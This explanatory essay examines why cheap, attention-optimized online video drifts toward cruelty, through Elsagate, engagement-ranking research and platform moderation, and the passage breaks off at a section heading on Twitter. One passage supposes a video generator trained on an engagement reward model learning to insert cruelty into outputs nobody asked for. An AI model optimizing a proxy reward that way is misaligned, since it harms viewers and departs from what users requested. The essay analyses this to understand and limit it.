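# Why cheap generated video drifts toward cruelty when it is optimized for attention

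## How attention pays for cheap video, and what "drift toward cruelty" means

Since the mid-2010s, people who make very cheap online video have several times turned to abuse, humiliation and gore to win views. The early cases on YouTube used costumed actors and stock animation. By 2026 the same sort of operation could use AI video generators, which turn a written description into a clip. The usual explanation is that platforms pay for attention and cruelty attracts it, so the cheapest producers end up making cruel videos. This is plausible, but it combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. It also matters outside the video platforms, because developers can use the same clicks, likes and watch time to train generative models.

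### How a recommender ranks videos

A recommender is the ranking system that chooses the next video for a viewer. YouTube wrote in 2021 that its recommender accounted for more viewing than subscriptions or search. Recommenders rank videos largely by predicted engagement, meaning the attention a platform records through clicks, watch time, completion, likes, comments and shares. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a platform may want loyal users or advertising revenue, but it uses engagement because it can measure that every time somebody scrolls, unlike progress toward either goal.

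In simplified form, the score of a video $v$ for a viewer $u$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,v)$$

Here $a$ runs over the actions a viewer might take, such as liking or sharing. $P$ is the probability of each action, which a model predicts from how similar viewers responded to similar videos. People at the company choose the weights $w_a$. Facebook's 2018 formula, as Narayanan reconstructs it from leaked documents, weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Since 2012, YouTube has mainly used expected watch time instead of click rate.

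"Ranked by engagement" only approximates how real systems work. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks Reels, its short vertical videos. The system gathers candidates, and a light model cuts them to between 10 and 100. Heavier models then predict how long the viewer will watch and whether they will finish the video, like it, hide it, or ask to see less of its kind. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta described in January 2026 adding survey answers on how well a video matched the viewer's interests. YouTube runs surveys too. These additional signals matter here because somebody who watches an upsetting clip to the end and regrets it produces a long watch time but a poor rating.

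The score has no term for why a person watched. In Narayanan's example, if one person in a thousand clicks on a disgusting advertisement out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system registers a success and leaves the people who recoiled out of the calculation.

A new video from an unknown account has no record to predict from, so platforms test it on a small audience first. Zou, whose team has made short videos for over a decade, and Xu describe this practice from the producer's side in *After One-Click Video* (2026). The platform might show the video to a hundred people, then to five hundred if it beats similar videos, and so on (these numbers are illustrative). Views end up extremely uneven, even within a single account. Narayanan cites a 2022 analysis in which an account's most viewed video had, on average, 64 times the views of its median video on TikTok and 40 times on YouTube.

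### How views become income

Platforms sell advertisers the attention that these systems hold, and pass part of the money to the people who upload videos. YouTube pays creators 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary long videos. It pools the revenue from Shorts, its brief vertical videos, because those advertisements run between videos. In YouTube's hypothetical example, Shorts in one country collect 100 million views and £100,000 of advertising revenue in a month, of which £10,000 goes to music licensing. YouTube allocates 1% of the remaining £90,000 to a creator with a million of those views, who keeps 45% of that, or £405.

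Each view earns little, so a channel needs a very large number of them to make much money. From February 2027, a channel will also need 10 million qualifying Shorts views in 90 days to receive any Shorts advertising money. One very popular video will decide whether a channel near that threshold gets any of this money.

Other programmes pay on similar terms. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 60% of it for Reels, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). Creator Fast Track also offers established creators from other platforms up to $3,000 a month for three months. For videos longer than a minute, TikTok (2024) bases its rewards on originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement.

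However, a cruel video may attract a large audience and earn nothing if reviewers or classifiers catch it. YouTube does not pay for views of Shorts that breach its guidelines on what advertisers will accept, and Meta pays only for "qualified" views. The financial incentive to make cruel videos is therefore weaker than the incentive to attract attention in general, and how much weaker depends on how much the platforms catch.

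A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap videos or articles to earn this kind of money. This business model is older than the feeds. Demand Media, which Zou and Xu take as their precedent, used software to find search terms with high advertising prices, paid freelancers $15 to $20 an item, and published more than 4,000 articles or videos a day. In 2011 Google changed its search ranking to push down such low-quality sites. The change affected about 11.8% of American queries.

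The present-day counterpart is AI slop, low-effort AI-generated content that people publish in volume to collect views. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed a Chinese operator who runs six TikTok accounts, each with over 100,000 followers. He reported earning more than $5,500 from TikTok in one month. He also sells his prompts and headlines to people he teaches, many of whom are housewives, students or unemployed.

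### The selection loop

Producers who work this way do not need a theory of what audiences like. They can find out by trying. Tang, Wikström and two colleagues did fieldwork among Chinese makers of AI slop between 2023 and 2025, and the ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) summarizes the routine they found. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The producer looks for clips that have already gone viral and works out a formula from them.
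2. They publish a few variants, often across several accounts.
3. The platform tries each variant on a small audience and widens the distribution of those that do well. The producer reads the view counts.
4. They drop the failures and mass-produce the winner with small changes. Other producers see it in their own feeds and start again from step 1.

This selection loop can make videos crueler even if nobody wants cruelty or decides to make videos about abuse. Suppose a producer posts ten animated stories about a family of cats, and the one where the parents throw the kitten out gets five times the views of the rest. The next batch will include more stories about abandoned kittens. If a harsher version does better again, the batch after that will be harsher. How fast the share of cruel videos would rise depends on the size of the advantage in views and how closely producers copy, which a small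 numerical model can show.

This explanation holds only if cruel variants attract more attention on average. A single hit is poor evidence of that because reach depends so much on luck, and a producer who copies one lucky clip may copy the wrong feature. Across thousands of clips the luck averages out and real differences in appeal remain, but those differences could as easily favour babies, food or motorcycles, and the loop would then amplify those instead.

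A video generator changes the loop mainly by making step 2 faster and cheaper. One maker told MPR News (2025) that each of his videos took an hour or two, and that his best month brought in $9,000. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes faster production, at seconds or minutes a clip. A typical producer in the Chinese fieldwork could make more than 50 videos a week. For longer material, Gizmodo's *As That Whole Tilly Norwood Thing Peters Out* reports that one Chinese company told the *Financial Times* its generated video cost a tenth as much as filming with actors, and that it produced 8,000 minutes of video in a single month. Making videos also takes less skill than it did. Tang and Wikström's interviewees described work they could do at home on a phone at almost no cost.

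Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, call the resulting strategy "brute force", a term borrowed from 404 Media that likens it to trying every combination of a lock. They describe accounts that partly or fully automate production to test platforms and audiences by posting in large quantities. YouTube tells creators that it evaluates each video on fresh data, so one flop need not hurt a channel, although frequent flops can.

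Generators also make scenes of abuse easier to produce. With actors, someone has to agree to perform the scene, and if the performer is a child, parents and labour law can limit what is filmed. With a generator, the cruel version costs about the same as the kind one, unless the software blocks the prompt. Producers can therefore try a wider range of videos, including kinds that used to be awkward to film.

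Higher volume also weakens the loop, because the time people have for trial viewing does not grow with uploads. Zou and Xu show that if users supply $\varepsilon X$ trial views a day, each carrying $c$ bits of information about quality, then each of $N$ new videos gets at most $c\varepsilon X/N$ bits. If uploads rise a hundredfold and trial views stay the same, that limit falls to a hundredth of its previous value. They think such a rise is conceivable. Zou's team once needed five days to make a five-minute animated explainer. By having a language model write animation code, rather than using a video generator, it could now make twenty a day if it stopped checking quality. With that many uploads, view counts would be noisier, and producers would more often copy videos that had succeeded by luck.

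### What counts as cruelty

Cruelty here means the depiction of suffering, abuse or humiliation as the main attraction of a video. A war film contains far more deaths than a one-minute clip of a father starving his daughter, but the deaths are part of a story, while the clip has nothing to offer except the starving. Horror is closer to the definition. Its audience comes to be frightened, usually knows the conventions, and mostly watches for dread and escape, but a horror film that offers little besides prolonged torment would count as cruel. Serial melodrama is even harder to classify, because it can be unclear whether a heroine's humiliation sets up her revenge or the revenge is an excuse to show the humiliation.

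Low quality is separate from cruelty, though the phrase "AI slop" tends to blur the two. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase. Among the defects people complained about, they coded 108 instances of visual degradation, such as melted objects and merged bodies, and 92 of moral transgression, which often involved mistreated animals. A video can have either defect without the other, so a better generator would fix the merged bodies but not the mistreatment of animals.

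Any count of cruel videos therefore depends on human judgment, and a good count includes how often the judges agreed. Stanusch and colleagues had two people decide independently whether videos contained AI imagery. They disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and about 4% afterwards. It is surely harder to judge whether suffering is a video's main attraction.

### Presence, over-representation and drift

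People who say that cheap video is drifting toward cruelty may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is presence, meaning that cruel videos exist in large numbers. A count with a stated definition and search method is enough to establish it. But a large number can still be a small share. YouTube reports over 200 billion daily views of Shorts, so even a genre with 20 million views a day would make up only one ten-thousandth of the total. The comments from Reddit users in Li and Banks, including one asking why so many of these videos showed animal abuse, are evidence of presence but don't show what share of videos are cruel.

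Cruel videos are over-represented when their share of what people see, $q$, is larger than their share of what producers upload, $p$. If $q$ is measured in views, the ratio $q/p$ equals the average views of a cruel video divided by the average views of all videos. Testing for over-representation requires a sample of uploads and a sample of views or recommendations, with cruelty defined the same way in both. An outsider can approximate the second sample by opening a fresh account and recording the videos it is shown. Sampling uploads is harder because search results and trending lists have already been ranked. Small samples also give unstable averages, because a few hits get most of the views.

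Content can be common without being over-represented in what people watch. In its 2021 post, YouTube said that uploads claiming the Earth is flat far outnumber those saying it is round, but get far fewer views on average. It also said it had no evidence that borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, is more engaging than average, and that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube has data that outsiders lack, but it also has an interest in this conclusion. It had been demoting borderline videos since 2019, so their later view counts reflected the demotion as well as audience demand. Much borderline content is also misinformation rather than cruelty. Still, the watch-time result is a reason to doubt that lurid videos always attract the most attention.

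Drift toward cruelty is a rise over time in the share of cruel videos among those made or shown. Detecting it requires at least two measurements that use the same definition and sampling. Measuring an earlier year from the videos still online is risky because platforms delete offending ones. The year will look less cruel than it was, making the share seem to have risen even if it hasn't.

Even a real rise in cruelty would not show that selection caused it, because generators may have made cruel scenes cheaper to produce, or a platform may have cut its moderation staff. It would be evidence for selection if producers whose cruel videos did well later made more of them than producers whose cruel videos did poorly. An experiment that hid view counts from randomly chosen producers would be a better test. When cruelty is over-represented among videos that get views, producers who copy those videos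 will copy the cruelty too, but payment rules and their own scruples can limit the drift.

### People choosing prompts, and models trained on engagement

In the process described so far, people do the optimizing. When a clip goes viral, producers change what they ask for, but the video generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay as its developer released them. Producers record what works in prompts, templates and paid tutorials. If software reads the view counts and writes the next prompt, the same loop runs faster, but the generator still doesn't change. The recommender does learn from engagement, but it only ranks videos that somebody has already made.

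A developer can also train the generator on engagement. They fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like or engage with an output, and then adjust the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher. If cruelty raised the score, it would appear in videos for people who never asked for it. Someone could request a cat coming home from school and get a cat in tears. Banning the worst channels would not help, because the tendency would be in the model everyone uses.

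The two processes need different tests. For producers, the evidence is a record of what they uploaded over time and what they knew about views when they did. For a trained model, the cleanest test is to give it the same prompts before and after training and compare the results. A surge of cruel uploads is not evidence that a model's weights have changed, and we can't infer what content farms are doing from a laboratory result about weights. Both processes favour cruelty only if it scores higher on the signals a platform records, which may not be true for every audience or signal.

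## Elsagate: disturbing children's videos on YouTube, 2014 to 2019

Elsagate is the name internet users gave in 2017 to a large number of YouTube videos that looked like children's entertainment but contained violence, sexual situations and frightening medical scenes. The name combines "-gate", the suffix used for political scandals, with Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, who appeared in many of the videos. Channels of this kind existed by 2014, parents were complaining by 2016, and newspapers began covering the story in November 2017.

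### The videos and their makers

Many of the videos starred adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa or the Joker, who acted out short scenes to music. Much of this was silly rather than cruel, with many pranks and toilet humour, but in the darker videos the characters attacked or injected one another. Other producers made cartoons with unlicensed copies of well-known characters. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019), the main study of the subject, describes a cartoon in which Peppa Pig, the piglet from a British preschool series, "accidentally" kills her father. The cartoon had been online since 2016 and had 1.3 million views, with many more likes than dislikes.

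People also used the name "Elsagate" for channels that filmed real children. The best known, Toy Freaks, showed a father and his two daughters, who were often scared or crying. It had about 8.5 million subscribers when YouTube closed it in November 2017. The trade site Tubefilter reported after an investigation that the father did not face criminal charges. Toy Freaks is closer to cruelty in the strict sense than most of the costume videos, because its videos so often focused on the children's distress.

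Most of the makers remain anonymous, but a few were found. In January 2017 Vietnam's broadcasting authority fined a 27-year-old channel owner in Ho Chi Minh City 30 million dong (US$1,340). According to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam man fined for suggestive YouTube parody channel* (2017), he had published suggestive clips of costumed characters and misleadingly labelled them as being for children. DTiNews, another Vietnamese outlet, reported that the authority had attributed the clips to a group of 20 people aged 18 to 20 and told them to remove the inappropriate ones. Later that year *The New York Times* traced a channel of counterfeit cartoons to a business in the same city, where a man said a team of about 100 people was producing the videos.

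Another group worked near Quebec City and posted identical material on several channels. One member said they were friends with no larger company behind them. China's role is less clear. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that many Elsagate videos originated there, but China News Service reported that many of the clips on Chinese platforms were copied from YouTube and that some were made locally.

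These operations fit the description of a content farm, and their costs were low. A live-action channel needed a few Halloween costumes. Members of r/ElsaGate, a Reddit forum that investigated the videos, identified the software behind the cartoons as CrazyTalk Animator, an off-the-shelf program. Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017) found this credible.

### How the videos reached small children

Producers filled their titles and tags with the names of popular characters and phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", which YouTube's search engine and recommender could match even though a three-year-old could not read them. The thumbnails, the still pictures viewers click on, were usually innocent. Papadamou and colleagues labelled a sample of videos by hand and found that about 70% of those with "Peppa" in the title were disturbing. They had searched for disturbing videos, so this figure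 doesn't describe Peppa Pig videos in general, but a parent could not have used the title to tell which ones were disturbing. Of the 710 disturbing videos, 18 were in YouTube's Education category.

The costume videos had no dialogue, so a clip from Quebec or Ho Chi Minh City could attract viewers in any country. When one video ended, YouTube's autoplay started another that the recommender had picked, so a toddler with a tablet might watch a whole series without anyone choosing the videos.

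This makes engagement an unusually poor guide to what the viewers wanted. Unlike an adult, a frightened two-year-old may not know how to leave a video, and so produces the same watch time as one who is enjoying it. The disguise also means that clicks measured the appeal of Peppa Pig and Elsa rather than of what happened to them in the videos.

### Bridle's explanation and its rivals

The best-known explanation came from James Bridle, a writer and artist, in a November 2017 essay called "Something is wrong on the internet". *The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) restates it. The argument starts with an ordinary children's hit. Its search terms become valuable, and other producers rush to match them, so YouTube soon has hundreds of near-copies. As a mild example, Bridle describes a wholesome group of entertainers with 16.4 million subscribers, whose video titles combine the alphabet, Christmas,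 Halloween, superheroes and the "Finger Family" song in different arrangements. Bridle compares such performers to people impersonating machines.

At the lower end of the market, animation workshops made videos from cheap 3D figures and stock audio, and Bridle suspects that software assembled some of them. Pranksters and parodists were making violent jokes about the same characters under the same keywords. Little moderation separated the two, so the workshops copied the dark material along with everything else. Bridle argues that after enough rounds of copying, nobody can tell who made a given video or what they meant by it. In a passage of the 2017 essay that Techdirt quotes, Bridle blames a violence "inherent in the combination of digital systems and capitalist incentives" rather than trolls.

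In Bridle's account, cruelty comes in from outside, through parody, and spreads because the videos have the right keywords, whereas in the selection loop it spreads because it gets more views. Bridle's account does not require cruelty to attract extra viewers, so Elsagate could have happened even on a platform whose audience was indifferent to cruelty or mildly put off by it, provided that the filters were weak and videos were easy to copy.

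Bridle's large collection of examples establishes that producers copied one another's titles and characters, but not whether dark plots appeared first in parodies and later in the commercial copies. Determining that order would require the upload histories of many channels.

Other explanations attribute clearer intentions to the makers, such as parody or malice. Some of the videos were certainly parodies. In a 2018 post, *The trouble with Peppa Pig*, the media scholar David Buckingham noted that some adults might find the violent Peppa Pig videos funny, and that *The Sun* had covered them more than a year before Bridle wrote. But someone joking for adults has no reason to tag the video for toddlers. This mislabelling, which the Vietnamese authority objected to, suggests that the makers wanted children's views, most likely for the advertising money. Malicious makers would use the same tags,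 but they would be less likely to have a staff of 100.

Others saw fetish material in the constant injections and pregnancies. Some members of r/ElsaGate believed in an organized conspiracy to groom children, with secret codes in the videos. Boing Boing reported this belief with obvious scepticism. Recurring themes are weak evidence of a shared sexual purpose, because video makers also repeat themes when they copy each other, and small children find doctors, needles, babies and toilets fascinating or frightening anyway. The evidence that predators sought out videos of real children is much stronger. In November 2017 YouTube turned off comments on more than 625,000 videos that predators had targeted. But many of these were innocent clips that children had uploaded themselves, so the predators' interest in them is little evidence of why adults made videos dressed as Elsa.

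The audience may also have been partly fake. Some costume channels had view counts so high that people suspected bots, many of the videos had like and dislike buttons disabled, and similar channels left hundreds of admiring comments on one another's videos. A member of the Quebec group denied buying views, and no proof of inflation has appeared. False counts would weaken the claim that millions of children watched, but they could still have driven the copying, because a producer in another country sees only the count on the page and would imitate a fraudulent hit as readily as a real one.

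These explanations can all be true of different videos. Money is the simplest explanation for the known commercial groups. Bridle is probably right that nobody planned the genre as a whole, but the claim about missing intent is weaker for single videos, because people wrote the scene in which Elsa loses her tongue, put on the costume, and chose the children's tags.

### How common the videos were

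Papadamou and colleagues tried to replace this sort of argument with a count. They released a first version in January 2019 and a revised one later. The results differ so much that it matters which version a reader has seen.

For the paper's first version, the researchers built a starting set of 1,574 videos. They took 64 search phrases from posts on r/ElsaGate and kept up to 30 results for each, which gave 893 videos. Another 181 came from channels that forum members had complained about. The remaining 500 were the most popular videos in five countries over four days in November 2018. From each starting video, the researchers followed YouTube's top ten recommendations, then the recommendations of those, for up to three steps, which added about 132,000 videos. The collection is not a random sample of YouTube or of children's television, because it was built outward from videos linked to Elsagate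 and from popular ones.

Two of the researchers and one of 66 students then watched and labelled each video in a subset, using these categories:

- "Suitable" videos were appropriate and interesting for children aged one to five.
- "Disturbing" videos targeted such children but contained things like sexual hints, scary scenes, child abuse, children driving, or characters eating huge portions of junk food.
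- "Restricted" videos were unfit for anyone under 17.
- "Irrelevant" videos were acceptable but meant for older viewers.

"Disturbing" is much broader than cruelty, so any percentage based on it overstates the share of videos whose main attraction is suffering. The annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed, so the labels are usable but far from consistent.

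The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new videos by what it has learned from labelled ones. It used the title, tags, thumbnail, view and like counts, and simple features such as length. The researchers left out frames from the video itself because adding them made the results slightly worse. The classifier sorted videos into the four categories correctly 61.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when the researchers merged disturbing and restricted videos into one "inappropriate" class and everything else into an acceptable one.

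Finally, the researchers simulated a toddler's browsing. A program searched for a phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random, then picked one of that video's recommendations at random, and continued for ten steps. It made 100 walks for each phrase. In the revision, the researchers removed inappropriate words from the Elsagate phrases so that the searches would be ones a family might plausibly make.

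| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the two-class classifier | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| Inappropriate share of collected videos | 8.6% of 133,806 | 1.05% of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos |
| Chance that a recommendation led from an acceptable video to an inappropriate one | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Walks from harmless search phrases that met at least one inappropriate video | 45% | 3.5% |

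In the revision, 0.45% of other videos for children and 0.72% of a random set of videos were also inappropriate. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), a thesis that includes the same research, keeps the lower figures.

YouTube may have improved during 2019, but the fall from 45% to 3.5% doesn't measure that improvement, because the sample, the search phrases and the classifier all changed. False alarms probably explain much of the fall. Half the videos in the first test set were inappropriate, so the reported accuracy and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the acceptable ones. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 8.6% of the whole collection even if every video had been harmless.

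The revised figure, 3.5% of walks, is probably too low. The researchers checked all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the new walks and confirmed 84.6% of them, about 286, as disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had not flagged and found that 1.6%, about five videos, were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed around 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it found. Because the estimate rests on so few videos, it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. If it is roughly right and the missed videos were evenly scattered, about 15% of the walks included a disturbing video.

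In both versions, the program encountered most of the inappropriate videos near the start of a walk, in the search results or at the first recommendation, and fewer after that. This does not support the popular picture of a recommender that leads a child from harmless cartoons into darker and darker ones. The 45% in the first version is also what chance would give, since ten independent draws, each with a 5.8% risk, produce at least one inappropriate video 45% of the time. The test was limited because a program that clicks at random has no viewing history, so YouTube could not tailor recommendations to it as it might for a real child. It was also limited to the main site, because YouTube offered researchers no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids, its separate app for children.

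### The needle in the haystack

When *The New York Times* asked about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, YouTube called them "the extreme needle in the haystack". A company representative told *Polygon* that 0.005% of the content on YouTube Kids was disturbing and against its policies, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems.

The 1.05% that Papadamou and colleagues found is 210 times YouTube's figure. Both figures can be correct, because YouTube was counting violations of its own rules on a filtered app, while the researchers applied a wider definition to the main site and looked in the places where complaints had come from.

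Even the company's number leaves room for a good deal of exposure. If a share $s$ of the videos that a child sees is disturbing, and the child sees $n$ videos, the chance of meeting at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

If $s$ is 0.005% and a child watches ten videos a day, or 3,650 a year, the chance of seeing at least one disturbing video in a year is about 17%. If the share is 1.05%, the chance is 10% after ten videos and 65% after a hundred. Across a platform, a billion views at a share of 0.005% would include 50,000 views of disturbing videos.

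This calculation relies on YouTube's figure for the share of content, but children do not watch all content equally. If the bad videos on the app had tiny audiences, exposure was lower. YouTube made this defence in March 2018, after *Business Insider* found conspiracy videos on YouTube Kids. According to Fortune (2018), the company replied that "no system is perfect" and that the videos had averaged just over 100 views on the app. On the main site, the Peppa Pig cartoon had 1.3 million views. A family's risk therefore depended heavily on whether it used the app or the main site, and many small children used the main site.

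### YouTube's response, 2017 to 2019

YouTube's first measures targeted advertising revenue. In June 2017 it changed its rules on children's characters in inappropriate situations, and in August it announced that such videos could no longer earn money from ads. The changes had little visible effect. In November it said it would also age-restrict these videos on the main site once somebody flagged them, which kept them off YouTube Kids too. Because toddlers don't report videos, this still depended on an older viewer noticing and complaining.

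YouTube made its large removals in the last week of November 2017, as several major advertisers were pausing their spending. It said it had closed more than 270 accounts, deleted over 150,000 videos, and taken advertisements off nearly two million videos and more than 50,000 channels that were "masquerading as family-friendly content". In December it said it would bring its moderation staff to 10,000. It later gave parents a setting that limited YouTube Kids to videos and channels they had approved. For families who found the setting and turned it on, it was a stronger protection than any filter.

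In early 2019, advertisers left again after a related scandal over predatory comments on videos of children. YouTube disabled comments on tens of millions of videos that showed minors, and thousands of apparently normal channels lost comments on all their videos, as Tubefilter (2019) reported. That August, YouTube tightened the rule most relevant to Elsagate and began removing videos that presented violent or sexual material as family entertainment, which it had previously only age-restricted.

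The best-known rules of 2019 came from a privacy case. In September Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of New York that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020 creators had to declare which videos were made for children, and YouTube stopped showing personalized advertising on those. The change made children's videos earn less, whether they were kind or cruel. This weakened the incentive to run a content farm for toddlers, but it gave those who stayed in the business no reason to prefer gentler plots. Bridle complains that the automated enforcement drove away many legitimate producers and still failed to protect children.

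Papadamou and colleagues collected their videos in November 2018, a year after the purge, and still found hundreds of disturbing ones. By January 2019 these had been online for 794 days on average, so a typical one dated from late 2016 and had stayed up through the whole clean-up. Only 10.6% of the disturbing videos were gone by then, compared with 8.0% of the suitable ones. In the revised study, 20.5% of the disturbing videos were gone by May 2019. These percentages cover only videos that the purge had missed, and they include videos that uploaders took down themselves.

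Most of the channels lasted too. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) reports that in mid-2021 only about 5% of the accounts with known disturbing videos had no videos left. The other 95% may have deleted the disturbing videos and continued with harmless ones, which would count as a success.

In 2021, *Wired* found dozens of grotesque animations for fans of the video games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. It noted that they were not on YouTube Kids and that much of the shocking content appeared only in the thumbnails. It also noted that the purge had made it harder to target children in the more obvious ways. The response seems to have pushed this material out of the children's app and away from Disney characters without ending the business. From 2025, similar videos were made with AI.

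### Presence, reach and the missing trend

YouTube's own deletions confirm that Elsagate videos existed in very large numbers, and some of them clearly reached a mass audience.

It is more doubtful that disturbing videos were over-represented in what people watched. In the sample that Papadamou and colleagues labelled by hand, disturbing and restricted videos tended to have fewer views and likes than the others. Suitable videos were also ahead in the revised study when the researchers compared only Elsagate-related videos. This agrees with what YouTube later said about borderline content, and it counts against the idea that small children preferred the cruel versions or that the recommender favoured them. But the comparison describes typical videos, and a few enormous hits could still have given the disturbing group a high average. The researchers also collected their data after YouTube had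 removed the most notorious channels, including Toy Freaks, which had 6.9 billion views and was removed a year before they started.

There are no good data on whether the videos drifted toward cruelty. The number of costume channels grew quickly in 2016, and several near-copies of one successful channel appeared within months, but children's video on YouTube was also growing quickly. Nobody measured the share of disturbing videos in 2014 and again in 2017, and neither the rise in press coverage nor the two versions of the Papadamou study can substitute for that measurement. If YouTube kept the upload dates and view counts of the 150,000 videos it deleted, it could check whether producers made darker videos after their earlier dark ones did well.

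## Why shocking content attracts attention, 2018 to 2025

The disturbing children's videos on YouTube reached huge audiences, but nobody has shown that children preferred them to harmless ones. The belief that shocking material has a general advantage rests on other evidence, and the best-known comes from Facebook. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that, according to the company's research, engagement rises as a post gets close to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. He added that people engage more with such posts on average "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

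### The borderline curve

Zuckerberg claimed that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more engagement it gets on average, up to the point where Facebook removes it. He said this pattern held in almost every category. Photos with revealing clothing got more engagement on average until Facebook started to limit their distribution, and so did offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He did not give cruelty as an example, but Facebook's rules also banned posts that celebrated "the suffering or humiliation of others" and 18 specific types of content, including some very graphic injuries. A sad or nasty story could stay well within those rules.

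If engagement rises with how shocking a post is, the most engaging post that Facebook allows will always be the one nearest the line, wherever Facebook draws it. If the company bans that post, the next most shocking one takes its place. This was Zuckerberg's answer to people who wanted Facebook to ban more. He proposed reducing distribution instead. A classifier would estimate how close each post came to the line, and Facebook would show the closest ones to fewer people, so that producers would gain nothing by approaching it.

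The penalty works only if it outweighs the advantage. Suppose a borderline post gets twice the engagement of an ordinary one from each person who sees it, and Facebook cuts its audience by 80%. The post then gets $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ times the ordinary engagement, and producers should lose interest. But if the classifier recognizes only half of the borderline posts, they average 1.2 times the ordinary engagement and are still worth making. The classifier would have to recognize more than 62.5% of them to remove the incentive. Zuckerberg admitted that, for some types of content, Facebook's human reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, and it is surely harder to judge whether a post is close to the line than whether it is over it.

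Zuckerberg did not publish the research, so outsiders can't tell how steep the curve was or which kinds of engagement it counted. An angry comment may have counted as much as an admiring one. His claim is still more credible because he was admitting that his company's product rewarded things its users disliked. He also compared the problem to cable news and tabloids, and so put some of the blame on human nature rather than on Facebook's decision to rank by engagement.

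Facebook first published a list of what it demotes in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021), and its parent company, Meta, has since shortened it. According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company replaced the guideline on borderline content with "a personalized ranking approach" in October 2023. That month it also ended two demotions that would have affected content farms, one for low-quality videos and one for pages that post unoriginal videos. It removed fourteen more guidelines in July 2025, including those on ad farms and on posts with suspicious virality.

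According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, also updated that month, the company makes borderline material, such as gory images, less visible to people "who prefer not to see it". Under the 2018 note, users would also have a choice, but the penalty would be on by default. A producer of gory clips now has more to gain from people who have not shown that preference, though how much more depends on how many people Meta puts in each group.

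### Why YouTube disagrees

YouTube adopted the same remedy in January 2019, announcing that it would recommend less borderline content. In the United States, watch time for such videos fell by 70% when they were recommended from channels viewers did not subscribe to. But YouTube rejected Zuckerberg's premise, pointing to a slight rise in total watch time after it demoted tabloid-style videos. It also reported that most viewers did not want borderline recommendations and many found them upsetting.

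Both companies could be right, because Zuckerberg was describing how people respond to a single post, while YouTube's watch-time result covered everything people watched over two and a half months. Someone might watch a lurid video to the end, then close the app in disgust or come back less often. The video would have high engagement even though that person spent less time on the platform overall.

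When a cheap video drives viewers away, the platform loses, but the producer has already collected the view. A content farm could therefore keep making videos that lower YouTube's total watch time, as long as each one gets more views than the farm's other ideas would.

### Negative headlines at Upworthy

Companies' summaries of their own research are hard to check, but one large set of experiments is public. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story, picked the most promising, and showed them to different visitors at random to see which got the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Of the 22,743 tests, they kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story. Those tests covered about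 54,000 headlines, shown 205 million times.

The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful", and negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful". In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people.

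Each test compared headlines for the same story, so the effect cannot come from sad stories being more important or better written. The experiment is good evidence about how headline wording affects clicks, but it can't show whether people prefer sad stories to happy ones. Individual tests can also make the average effect seem larger than it is. In one, a headline about imagining an assault at work had a click rate of 0.92%, while one addressed to people who support the troops had a rate of 0.21%. Those headlines differ in many ways besides the number of negative words.

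The researchers had predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness did. Fear and moral language reduced clicks, and anger had no clear effect. Upworthy's headlines also got fewer clicks over time, which the researchers suggest was because readers had grown used to the style.

A *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* later concluded that tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, which make up 22% of the archive, were not fully randomized. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, its team worked with the researchers behind six published studies and found that no result changed materially. Reiss and Roggenkamp, in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (2025), reanalysed the headline study, reproduced its key results exactly, and found that they held under other statistical models.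 Negative words had a real but small effect on Upworthy's clicks.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

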